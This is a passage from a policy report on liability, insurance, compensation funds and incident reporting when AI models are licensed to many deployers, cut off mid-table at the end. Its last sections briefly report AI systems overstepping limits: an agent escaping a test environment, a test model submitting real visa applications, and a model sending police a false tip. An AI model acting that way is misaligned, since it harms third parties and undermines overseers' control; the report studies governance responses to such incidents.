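Under deployer liability, each licensee would pay up to 1 million for the correction, but none would pay the full 3 million alone. The five could split the cost equally, each paying 600,000 and gaining 400,000. But the correction reaches every licensee, including any that refuses to contribute. If one refuses, the other four can still pay 750,000 each and gain 250,000, while the one that refused saves the full 1 million. If two refuse, the remaining three would have to pay 1 million each and would gain nothing. Each licensee therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and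 the deal fails if more than one waits. They may not know who the others are, since licences are often confidential.

The licensor could avoid this problem by selling the corrected version separately. At 750,000 each, all five licensees would buy it, and the licensor would earn 3.75 million. But a licensor that withholds the fix for a known danger until customers pay is likely to be sued itself, and if a licensee delayed buying the fix, its users would stay at risk.

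Making deployers pay for accidents may also lead them to choose safer models, which would reward careful licensors, but only if deployers can tell which models are safer. Shavell shows that if buyers know the average risk of a type of product but not the risk of each seller's version, no seller can charge more for being careful, so without liability sellers spend nothing on safety. A clinic choosing between two models with the same published test scores is in much the same position as those buyers.

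Under joint liability, companies take both precautions if the loss is finally divided in the right proportions. If the licensor bears a share *s* of all the harm, correcting the model saves it 5*s* million, so it will spend the 3 million needed only if its share is at least 60%. A licensee's check saves the licensee 400,000 × (1 − *s*), which justifies the check only if the licensor's share is at most 75%. Courts that set the licensor's share anywhere between 60% and 75% would get both precautions, but judges do not know these figures and would divide the loss according to blame rather than to set incentives. Charging each company for the harm from its own layer would be better still, if investigators could trace it.

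Licensees can end up waiting for one another under joint liability too. If the licensor's share is 55%, the correction saves it 2.75 million, which is 250,000 less than the correction costs. Any one licensee would save 450,000 and could profitably cover the gap alone, but each would prefer that another did. Guttel describes a general problem in which several parties can prevent the same harm but rely on one another to do so. Each may also expect the liability to be divided so widely that its own share costs less than the precaution. When precautions only work well together, Guttel finds that the parties spend too much instead.

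Juries could also change how fault is divided. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors shifted some of the fault from a generative AI system to the person using it. If real jurors do this, and each defendant pays only its own share, the companies will save less in damages by making the system safer. The study recommends joint liability among careless deployers and users, and finds that jurors are unlikely to blame an innocent deployer just so that the victim gets paid.

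Joint liability works best where one company can supervise the others, as a main contractor oversees subcontractors, according to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*. It suggests that parties who act independently should each pay only for their own share. By that reasoning, joint liability suits a licensor that runs the model on its own servers and can see what customers do with it. It is less suitable when the copies run where the licensor has no access.

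Courts may not be able to tell which company caused a particular accident. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) argues that each party should then pay in proportion to the probability that it was the cause. Take the health-software firm whose product made 60 errors, 8 of which the unmodified model also made. If the firm pays 52/60, or 87%, of the loss from every error, it pays the equivalent of 52 losses, which is the number it caused. If courts instead make the company that more likely caused an error pay the whole loss, the firm pays for all 60 and the licensor has no reason to correct the 8 errors its own model made. Failure rates can therefore create sensible incentives over many cases even if they are weak evidence in any one patient's case.

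### When licence fees cancel out the rule

The five-licensee table assumes fixed fees, but a licensor that expects to pay damages will charge for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms do their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as safety data grows, but each further improvement takes more data than the last.

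In this economic model, dividing the same liability differently between the licensor and the licensees changes only the licence fees. Suppose a licence is worth 4 million to a licensee, but a flaw in the AI will cause 1 million of harm, and the two companies have equal bargaining power. They have 3 million to share, so each gets 1.5 million. If the licensee pays the victims, the fee is 1.5 million. If the licensor pays them, it charges 2.5 million and keeps 1.5 million. Fixing the flaw raises the amount to share to 4 million, so the licensor gains 500,000 per licence under either rule. With five licences it gains 2.5 million, which doesn't cover the 3 million cost of the fix.

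Tsoy concludes that the provider may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of what its customers gain. The customers would be willing as a group to pay it more, but they don't because they negotiate separately.

This argument is a serious challenge to the idea that the model's safety depends on which company is liable. But it holds only if the companies know the risk when they negotiate and the licensor can write the licensee's safety spending into the contract. Neither condition is realistic when a flaw appears only in response to a rare phrasing that nobody has discovered. If the flaw comes to light halfway through a three-year, fixed-fee licence, a liable licensor saves the full 5 million by correcting it. The choice of rule should therefore matter most for unexpected flaws. It also matters if the liable company cannot pay, or if a cap limits what the licensee can recover.

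Adding new liability is different from moving existing liability around. In Tsoy's model, new liability usually raises spending on safety if that spending can prevent the accidents. If the spending mostly can't prevent them, new liability lowers profits and leaves the companies with less reason to invest.

In the model, one company's effort can also replace another's. Suppose each firm wants safety training worth 100 units in total and the provider supplies 40, so the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the firm cuts its own to 30 and the product is no safer. Safety improves only when the provider contributes more than 100, and by then the firm has stopped contributing. Higher spending by the provider therefore doesn't prove that the product is safer, though it may still save money, because one company does the work once instead of five companies each doing it.

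### Weak rules that make products less safe

A licensor may also cut its spending when the law makes someone else responsible. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model, in effect a licensor and a licensee. The licensor sets the model's initial level of safety and the licensee can then raise it, with each increase costing more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests. The regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and both know it in advance.

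In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table shows what the paper's formulas give when the companies split revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety on delivery | Final safety | Licensor's profit | Licensee's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Licensee must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
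| Licensor must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Licensor must reach 0.50, licensee 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the licensor invests in safety because the licensee would otherwise sell a less safe product that brings in less revenue. Once the law requires the licensee to reach a safety level of 0.49, the licensor can deliver a model with no safety work. The licensee then does all the safety work itself, because it still earns slightly more than it would by leaving the market. The product ends up a little less safe than without the law, and nearly all the profit goes to the licensor. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and at worst safety falls by about a quarter.

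Requiring both companies to spend a minimum amount on safety can make both better off. Each would gain if the other spent more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A legal requirement removes that worry, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove a more general result in a later version of the paper, where the companies can also invest in performance. Some weak minimum for the licensee backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without it. In their example with three specialist firms, a single minimum for all of them lowers safety in all three markets. Letting the companies bargain over the revenue split did not prevent the problem in simulations of almost 50,000 combinations of rules and splits.

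A minimum safety standard cannot reduce spending on safety if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway, or if it applies only to the licensor. A weak standard also cannot reduce spending if the market gives the companies no reason to invest in safety in the first place. The analysis assumes that the licensee can see exactly how safe the delivered AI model is, which would not be true if the model had a hidden dosing error.

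Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining. The timing of the fee probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the licensor negotiates after finishing its safety work, so a licensee that must do more of the work itself will pay less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split beforehand, so the licensor can leave the work to the licensee without losing revenue. Small licensees that accept published prices are closer to the second situation, unless they can easily switch to another model.

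Laufer and colleagues, unlike Tsoy, model only minimum safety requirements, so their result applies to liability only by analogy. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who then relax their own checks.

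A negligence rule for deployers is the closest match to a legal minimum, because a company that meets the standard of care avoids liability. If courts required little care from deployers and none from licensors, the same thing could happen. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for accidents however careful it was, so it has a reason to want a better model at any level of safety. Whether it gets one still depends on its bargaining power.

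### Evidence from accidents and hospitals

Many US states have weakened joint liability since the 1980s, typically by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the blame passes a certain level, often 50%. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) compared accidental deaths across states between 1981 and 2004, before and after these reforms. It left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Most of the remaining deaths had causes such as falls, drownings, suffocation and fires.

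The reforms reduced these deaths by 2.8%, or about 1,400 a year if every state had adopted them. The effect was similar for deaths outside hospitals, so better treatment of the injured probably doesn't explain it. It also grew over time, as it would if people adjusted to the law gradually. Carvell and colleagues think potential defendants became more careful. Under full joint liability, a careless company with little money can expect the victim to collect from a richer one, but after reform it is more likely to have to pay for its own share of the harm.

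However, an earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues say their result differs mainly because they treated overdoses separately and allowed for each state's existing trend. Both choices are reasonable, but the result is not settled if it depends on them.

Studies of medicine support the same conclusion. Currie and MacLeod found fewer complications of labour and delivery after such reforms. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study by Iizuka that linked the reforms to fewer preventable medical complications. Hospitals resemble licensors and doctors resemble licensees in one respect, because the hospital usually has more money and the doctor makes many of the decisions.

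This evidence suggests that joint liability does not always make companies more careful, but it applies poorly to AI models. It covers all kinds of defendants and does not isolate cases where liability moved between a supplier and an assembler. Many of those defendants had no contract that let them pass on the cost. More importantly, Carvell and colleagues point out that weakening joint liability can increase accidents if the richest defendant is also the one best able to prevent them. In the running example, that defendant is the licensor, since only it can correct the weights for everyone.

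Manufacturers of physical goods can often isolate a bad part and replace it. A carmaker with a faulty brake, for example, can test the brake by itself and perhaps buy another supplier's. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and backups that make this possible. A company that replaces its model may have to repeat its fine-tuning and all its tests. The threat of liability may therefore improve safety less when it falls on an AI licensee than when it falls on a carmaker.

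### Data that would decide the question

No field data yet show how model licensors respond to liability. Because a licensor usually sells the same model everywhere, its response would be hard to detect by comparing countries that adopt the EU's new product liability rules at different times, as in the test in the American states. If a licensor corrects a flaw because of Hungary's law, customers in Spain get the correction too, so a comparison of the two countries could find no difference even if the law had worked. Comparing countries is more promising for clinics and other local deployers, whose own checks can differ by country.

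Researchers could study licensors by checking whether OpenAI corrects flaws faster when they affect the US government, whose agreement does not cap liability for negligent injury. But a correction to a shared model would reach every customer, so researchers would do better to compare how quickly a licensor corrects flaws for which it expects to bear most of the cost and equally serious flaws for which it expects to bear little.

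For each flaw, the researchers would need to know when the licensor learned of it, when the licensor offered a correction, what the correction cost, and when each licensee installed it. They would also need the licence fees, the liability terms and a record of the accidents in each product, including products whose makers never changed anything. If the licensor's liability rises and corrections come sooner, the rule is making the model safer. If only the fees rise, Tsoy's prediction is closer to the truth. If licensors cut their own testing after a weak rule for deployers takes effect, the danger Laufer and colleagues identified is real.

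## What happens when the liable company cannot pay

The threat of damages makes a company careful only if it has money to lose. The health-software firm's tests cost 20,000 and cut its risk of a 1 million loss from 10% to 4%, which would save a solvent firm 60,000 on average. A firm with assets of only 300,000 can't lose more than that, so the tests would save it 18,000 on average, less than they cost, and it has no financial reason to run them. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Its patients are more likely to get hurt, and less likely to receive compensation if they do.

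A defect in the shared model makes the problem worse, because every licensee may face claims in the same few months. Small licensees could fail together, and those that survive would all seek reimbursement from the same licensor.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app and a defendant in the *Garcia* case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself.

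Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The figures support this. The company spent $75.8 million on computing and staff from January to August 2026, while eight months at its record monthly revenue of $5.3 million would have brought in only $42.4 million. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits destroy AI companies, but it shows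 that a company facing serious injury claims can run out of money for other reasons.

Character.AI may not have much left for the people it owes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims Character.AI holds. The judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them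 around the end of the month.

If the company kept losing $8–9 million a month, as it was in August, it would by then have lost more than $20 million since filing. Secured lenders and the professionals who run the bankruptcy also generally get paid before people with injury claims. So families who still have claims probably can't expect full payment from the company, although any liability insurance it bought could help them.

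The families' position depends on how far their cases had got. Character.ai had agreed to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's, earlier in the year, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. Settlement money that arrived before the summer is probably safe, because a bankruptcy court can usually reclaim such payments only if the company made them in the 90 days before filing. Any instalment still due would be an ordinary debt. Families who had not settled can't continue their lawsuits against the company without the court's permission, and have to file claims in the bankruptcy instead.

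Victims usually can't pursue the buyer for past injuries either. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The same models can therefore keep running under a new owner while the debts stay with the old company. The new owner would answer for its own conduct after the sale, and its protection from earlier claims has limits. General Motors sold its business on similar terms in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the sale order did not bar claims over a faulty ignition switch, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not properly notified the people affected. By that reasoning, claims might survive the sale of a model if the licensor hid a dangerous flaw, but victims would have a weaker argument if nobody had found the flaw.

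Google is the obvious alternative source of payment for families with unsettled claims. It hired away the company's founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) values that 2024 deal at $2.7 billion. One company's bankruptcy does not normally stop lawsuits against its co-defendants, but a family would still have to prove that Google was responsible for the harm.

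If Character Technologies were bankrupt and Google lost such a case and paid its share, Google would become one of its creditors. Under American bankruptcy law, a co-defendant cannot claim reimbursement until it has paid the victim. If it instead takes over the victim's claim, it must wait until the victim has been paid in full. These rules protect victims, but a solvent company's right to recover money from a bankrupt one may be worth almost nothing as a result.

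Someone injured more recently might not have a wealthy company to sue. Bot Mutiny notes that Character Technologies had begun fine-tuning open-weight models instead of training its own, to save money. Anyone hurt by such a model would have to seek compensation from a bankrupt deployer or from a developer that had given its weights away and might be in another country.

The sale could also affect the evidence. After 42 state attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' conversations, the company said the buyer would not receive accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family that has not yet sued may need those conversations to prove its case. The court should therefore make sure someone preserves them before the old company closes.

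### The running example with a bankrupt firm

Suppose the patient lost 1 million, and the health-software firm is bankrupt and uninsured and pays its creditors 10% of what it owes. The licensor is solvent, and the clinic took reasonable care. The table shows how much the patient would collect.

| Rule | The weights caused the wrong dose | The firm's fine-tuning caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the licensor is liable, for flaws in its own weights | 1 million | Nothing |
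| Deployers are liable | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint liability under the EU Directive | 1 million | 100,000 |

Under a strict form of deployer liability, the patient could collect the remaining 900,000 from the clinic, even though the clinic had done nothing wrong. Under a negligence rule, the patient would bear that loss.

Joint liability protects the patient only if the licensor's part of the product was also defective. Suppose it was, and a court assigns the firm 30% of the blame. The licensor pays 1 million and has a claim for 300,000 against the firm, but collects only 30,000. It therefore bears 970,000 instead of the 700,000 it would have borne if the firm had been solvent.

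The patient also has good reason to sue the licensor directly. If the bankrupt firm recovers 200,000 from the licensor under its licence, that money is normally shared among all the firm's creditors. If claims against the firm total 10 million, the patient would get 20,000 of it.

The AI LEAD Act bill would make a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer, but not a developer in place of an insolvent deployer. That gap hardly matters if the model's weights caused the harm, because the licensor is liable anyway. But if the insolvent deployer's fine-tuning caused it, the patient can claim only against that company.

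Congress could require the licensor to pay when the liable customer cannot. Supporters could argue that the licensor chose its customer and could have checked that customer's finances. The licensor would object to paying for another company's mistake in a copy of the model it may not be able to see. A better rule would require anyone who licenses a model for medical use to confirm that the customer has adequate insurance, and would make the licensor pay in the customer's place only if it failed to check. The licensor can check insurance without seeing any patient's data.

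Under the rule for insolvent developers, if a shared flaw bankrupts the licensor, every licensee with injured customers must pay in its place at the same time. A phone maker could probably afford this, but a clinic might not be able to.

### Insurance for AI harm

Such requirements work only if licensees can buy the insurance. Most businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure outsiders, and until recently few of these policies mentioned AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional clauses from Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms, to exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. If the health-software firm's policy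 had such a clause, the insurer would probably pay nothing for the patient's injury.

Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands of claims from the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 licensees for up to 1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The expected cost is 1 million a year, or 10,000 per licensee, whether or not the licensees share a model. The risk to the insurer is very different:

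- **Separate faults.** If each licensee's accidents are independent of the others', the chance of more than five claims in a year is below 1 in 1,000. An insurer with 5 million in reserve is fairly safe.
- **One shared flaw.** If all the claims would come from a single flaw, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 100 claims. The insurer needs 100 million in reserve.

If it costs 5% a year to keep money in reserve, the extra 95 million costs 4.75 million a year, or 47,500 per licensee. A fair premium would then be several times the expected loss, even though no licensee had become more dangerous. An insurer can reduce this cost by covering customers that use different models, or by passing some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Both options help less when a few developers supply most of the models.

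Software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that analyses cyber risk, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Cyber insurers had already begun to limit what they pay for such events. Chubb, for example, sells policies with a separate limit for "widespread events", which hit many customers through the same software or supplier. An insurer could write a similar limit for each AI model, but it would first have to find out which model is inside every product its customers use, and licences may keep that secret.

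In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover made for AI, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a customer's model first, and the cover is meant to pay if the model later performs worse than expected. That suits a chatbot whose answers get worse over time, but it may not suit the firm in the running example, because the wrong dose was already in the weights when the model was tested and performance never declined. The firm should look for a policy that covers injury to patients whatever the cause.

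Large developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims. If the patient's loss were a million dollars, $300 million would cover only 300 losses of that size, and a flaw in a widely used model could cause more.

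### Channelling liability to one insured company

Nuclear law makes one company buy the insurance for everyone instead of relying on many separate policies. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident, and its suppliers are not liable to the victims, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee up to a set amount. It can recover what it pays only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it or from a person who caused the damage on purpose.

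The United States gets nearly the same result under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operator's coverage to pay for whoever is liable. Each plant site has private insurance of $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, spread over several years. With some 95 reactors and a small surcharge, the total is about $16 billion. Beyond that amount, Congress decides what to do.

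If the law channelled all liability for an AI model to one company, as nuclear law does to the plant operator, victims would know whom to sue and could be paid before anyone traced the fault. Insurers would also not have to cover the same flaw under many separate policies. But the law would have to choose which company is liable. The closest equivalent to the plant operator is the company running the model, which would often be a small licensee, and the licensor would then escape liability as the maker of a reactor part does. The licensor is usually the better choice for a shared defect, because it is richer and can correct the weights.

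Channelling all liability to the licensor would protect the patient even if the firm's fine-tuning had caused the wrong dose and the firm were bankrupt. But the firm would then have little reason to test its own work. Nuclear insurers deal with a similar problem by inspecting plants, but a plant stays in one place and needs a government licence. A licensor's insurer would have to inspect products at hundreds of companies, or persuade the licensor to forbid fine-tuning. If the weights were openly released, the insurer could not find all the copies.

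The shared second layer is more promising, as long as the contributors use different models. An accident at one reactor normally leaves the other operators able to pay, but contributors that all licensed one flawed model would need the money at the same time. A pool of competing developers would be safer, though there are only a few large ones, so each would have to promise far more than a reactor operator does. Careful developers would also have to pay for a careless rival's accident, which might give them a reason to insist on common safety standards.

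### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims even when no company is left to sue. Article 8(5) of the EU's Product Liability Directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for people injured by defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Under the directive, the money should preferably not come from taxpayers. EU countries already have a similar system for road accidents, in which insurer-funded national bodies pay victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. But Article 8(5) is optional, so it doesn't help victims in countries without such a scheme.

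The US vaccine injury scheme goes further and pays whether or not the manufacturer could afford to. Lawsuits had driven several companies out of vaccine production by the mid-1980s, so in 1986 Congress created a fund financed by a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person has to apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, but does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official table and appeared within the listed time, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. In return, payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, a limit Congress has never raised, and manufacturers have strong protection from lawsuits. Hilbert cites vaccine rules as one of the precedents for closing the remaining gaps in AI accountability.

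A levy on model licences could finance a similar fund. A 1% levy on the health-software firm's 200,000 licence fee would raise 2,000 a year, so 500 such licences would pay for one injury like the patient's each year. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same, so the firm would gain nothing by testing its product. The fund should be able to charge more for products with worse records and recover its payments from any liable company that still has money.

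The table of injuries is harder to copy. Researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and clinics record which vaccine each patient received and when. No comparable evidence links particular injuries to AI models, and a patient who got a wrong dose may not know that a model was involved. An AI fund could start with a narrower group, such as patients who have already proved a claim against a bankrupt company. That would cover the health-software firm's patient, and the fund would not have to decide which of thousands of other injuries came from an AI model.

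## Who should report incidents, and to whom

Compensation comes after people are hurt, but a prompt warning about the patient's wrong dose might have kept the phone user safe. Companies that may not know of one another would have had to share that warning. The clinic sees the patient fall ill, while the licensor is best placed to recognise that the same weights have caused trouble elsewhere. The phone maker and the cloud host's customers need the warning because their copies have the same flaw.

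Pooling complaints would reveal such a flaw much sooner. Suppose each of ten licensees normally averages one unexplained complaint about a dose per year, and a flaw in the weights raises that average to two. If complaints arrive independently, a single licensee will get two or more in 26% of normal years, but all ten together will get 20 or more in only about 0.35% of normal years.

### Three ways to organise reporting

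Each company could report its own cases to the authority that supervises it. This is simple, and no company has to rely on another's honesty. But the clinic's report might go to a medical regulator and the phone maker's to a consumer safety office, and neither would have a reason to compare the two reports. The clinic may not know which model its software contains.

Alternatively, the licensor could collect cases from all its licensees and report for everyone. It can test the original weights and correct them, so its reports would probably be the most informative. However, it has an interest in blaming its customers' settings, and its customers may hesitate to describe their failures to a supplier that sells a competing product. Nobody else would have a duty to report an incident that the licensor withheld.

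Under a third design, the licensor and the licensees would both report to a public body, which would alert the other companies that use the model. If one company failed to report an incident, the body might still learn of it from another. The body would receive several reports about the same injury, though, and it would need to know who uses the model. It could ask the licensor to forward the alert to its customers, but for openly released weights it would have to publish a notice, which some users might not read.

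There is little research on which design for an incident reporting system works best. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals differed and even conflicted in their design choices, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each choice was appropriate. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

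### Reports on high-risk products in the EU

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the national authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

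The provider must then report to the authorities itself. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, allows up to 15 days, 10 if someone has died, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Each period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Read literally, this could leave a provider only eight of the 15 days if its customer waits a week before telling it. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

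Reports normally go to the country where the incident happened, and that country must immediately notify the Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office receives reports directly from providers that it alone supervises, such as a licensor that sells a high-risk product built on its own model. The Commission could therefore compare incidents across countries. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting is meant to provide an "early warning system" that lets authorities identify harmful patterns.

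The warning can still fail to reach other licensees. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. The health-software firm would have to warn its other clinics, but neither article requires it to tell the licensor whose model it uses. If the licensor never hears of the injury, it cannot warn the phone maker.

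Most of these duties have not started. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, which include Articles 20 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the test for what counts as high-risk, so Article 73 probably binds nobody until that test applies. The guidance also appears unfinished. The latest known version is the draft that the European Commission published for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

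The patient's injury falls under the EU's medical device law, which already applies. Article 73 will not cover it, even after August 2028, because for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Under the device law, the manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national device authority, or 10 if a patient has died or become seriously and unexpectedly worse. The law also covers malfunctions that could have caused such harm but did not. If the manufacturer takes corrective action, it must send a safety notice to the device's users.

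### Reports by the model's provider

The licensor has a separate duty under Article 55 of the AI Act as the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must track and document serious incidents and possible corrections, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Unlike the high-risk rules, this duty already applies to new models.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within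 60 days of the resolution.

The Code also requires licensors to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and to tell their customers how to report a problem. But it does not require the health-software firm to report one, or the licensor to alert its other customers. Those customers might learn of the flaw from the updated documentation that a model's provider must give to companies building on the model, if they read the new version.

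A licensee that suspects a licensor of neglecting these duties can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel*. But it would need some evidence, and the most useful evidence would probably be other licensees' incidents.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early case for this system. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that OpenAI told the AI Office about it and that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that an agent could escape its test environment without causing any of the harms listed in the definition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. If the Commission still has to ask for the number, the companies' reports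 probably haven't given it a complete record.

### State laws and the White House order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe, injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer.

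To count as a catastrophe under SB 53, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with building a weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Wrong doses would therefore fall outside the law even if they killed hundreds of patients. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar definition but gives developers 72 hours to report.

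American medical device law is more useful for ordinary injuries. A hospital generally has ten working days to tell the manufacturer that a device may have caused a serious injury, and the manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration. A doctor's office has no such duty. If the health-software firm's product counts as a device, the agency would learn of the patient's injury, but the phone maker might not.

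The White House has made the broadest but least precise demand. In October 2026, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one when that failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

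On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It said this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the requirements apply to all AI companies, but that the statement did not specify any penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

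The statement does not define an incident or name an office to receive reports. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, so its legal force may depend on promises that only those companies made. A phone maker that runs a licensed model can't tell from the text whether the duty applies to it. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public". None of the state laws requires a warning to other licensees. A public account of every incident would give them one, but the task force made its demand about only one group of incidents.

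The task force held its first formal meeting the following week (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and chose Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that it covers "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's safeguards by taking significant actions nobody instructed, as well as near misses. It doesn't cover a model that gives the wrong dose when asked about a drug, so it would help companies learn from the visa applications but not from the patient's injury.

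The table compares these rules. None of them clearly requires anyone to warn the model's other licensees.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must a licensee that only runs the model report? |
|---|---|---|---|
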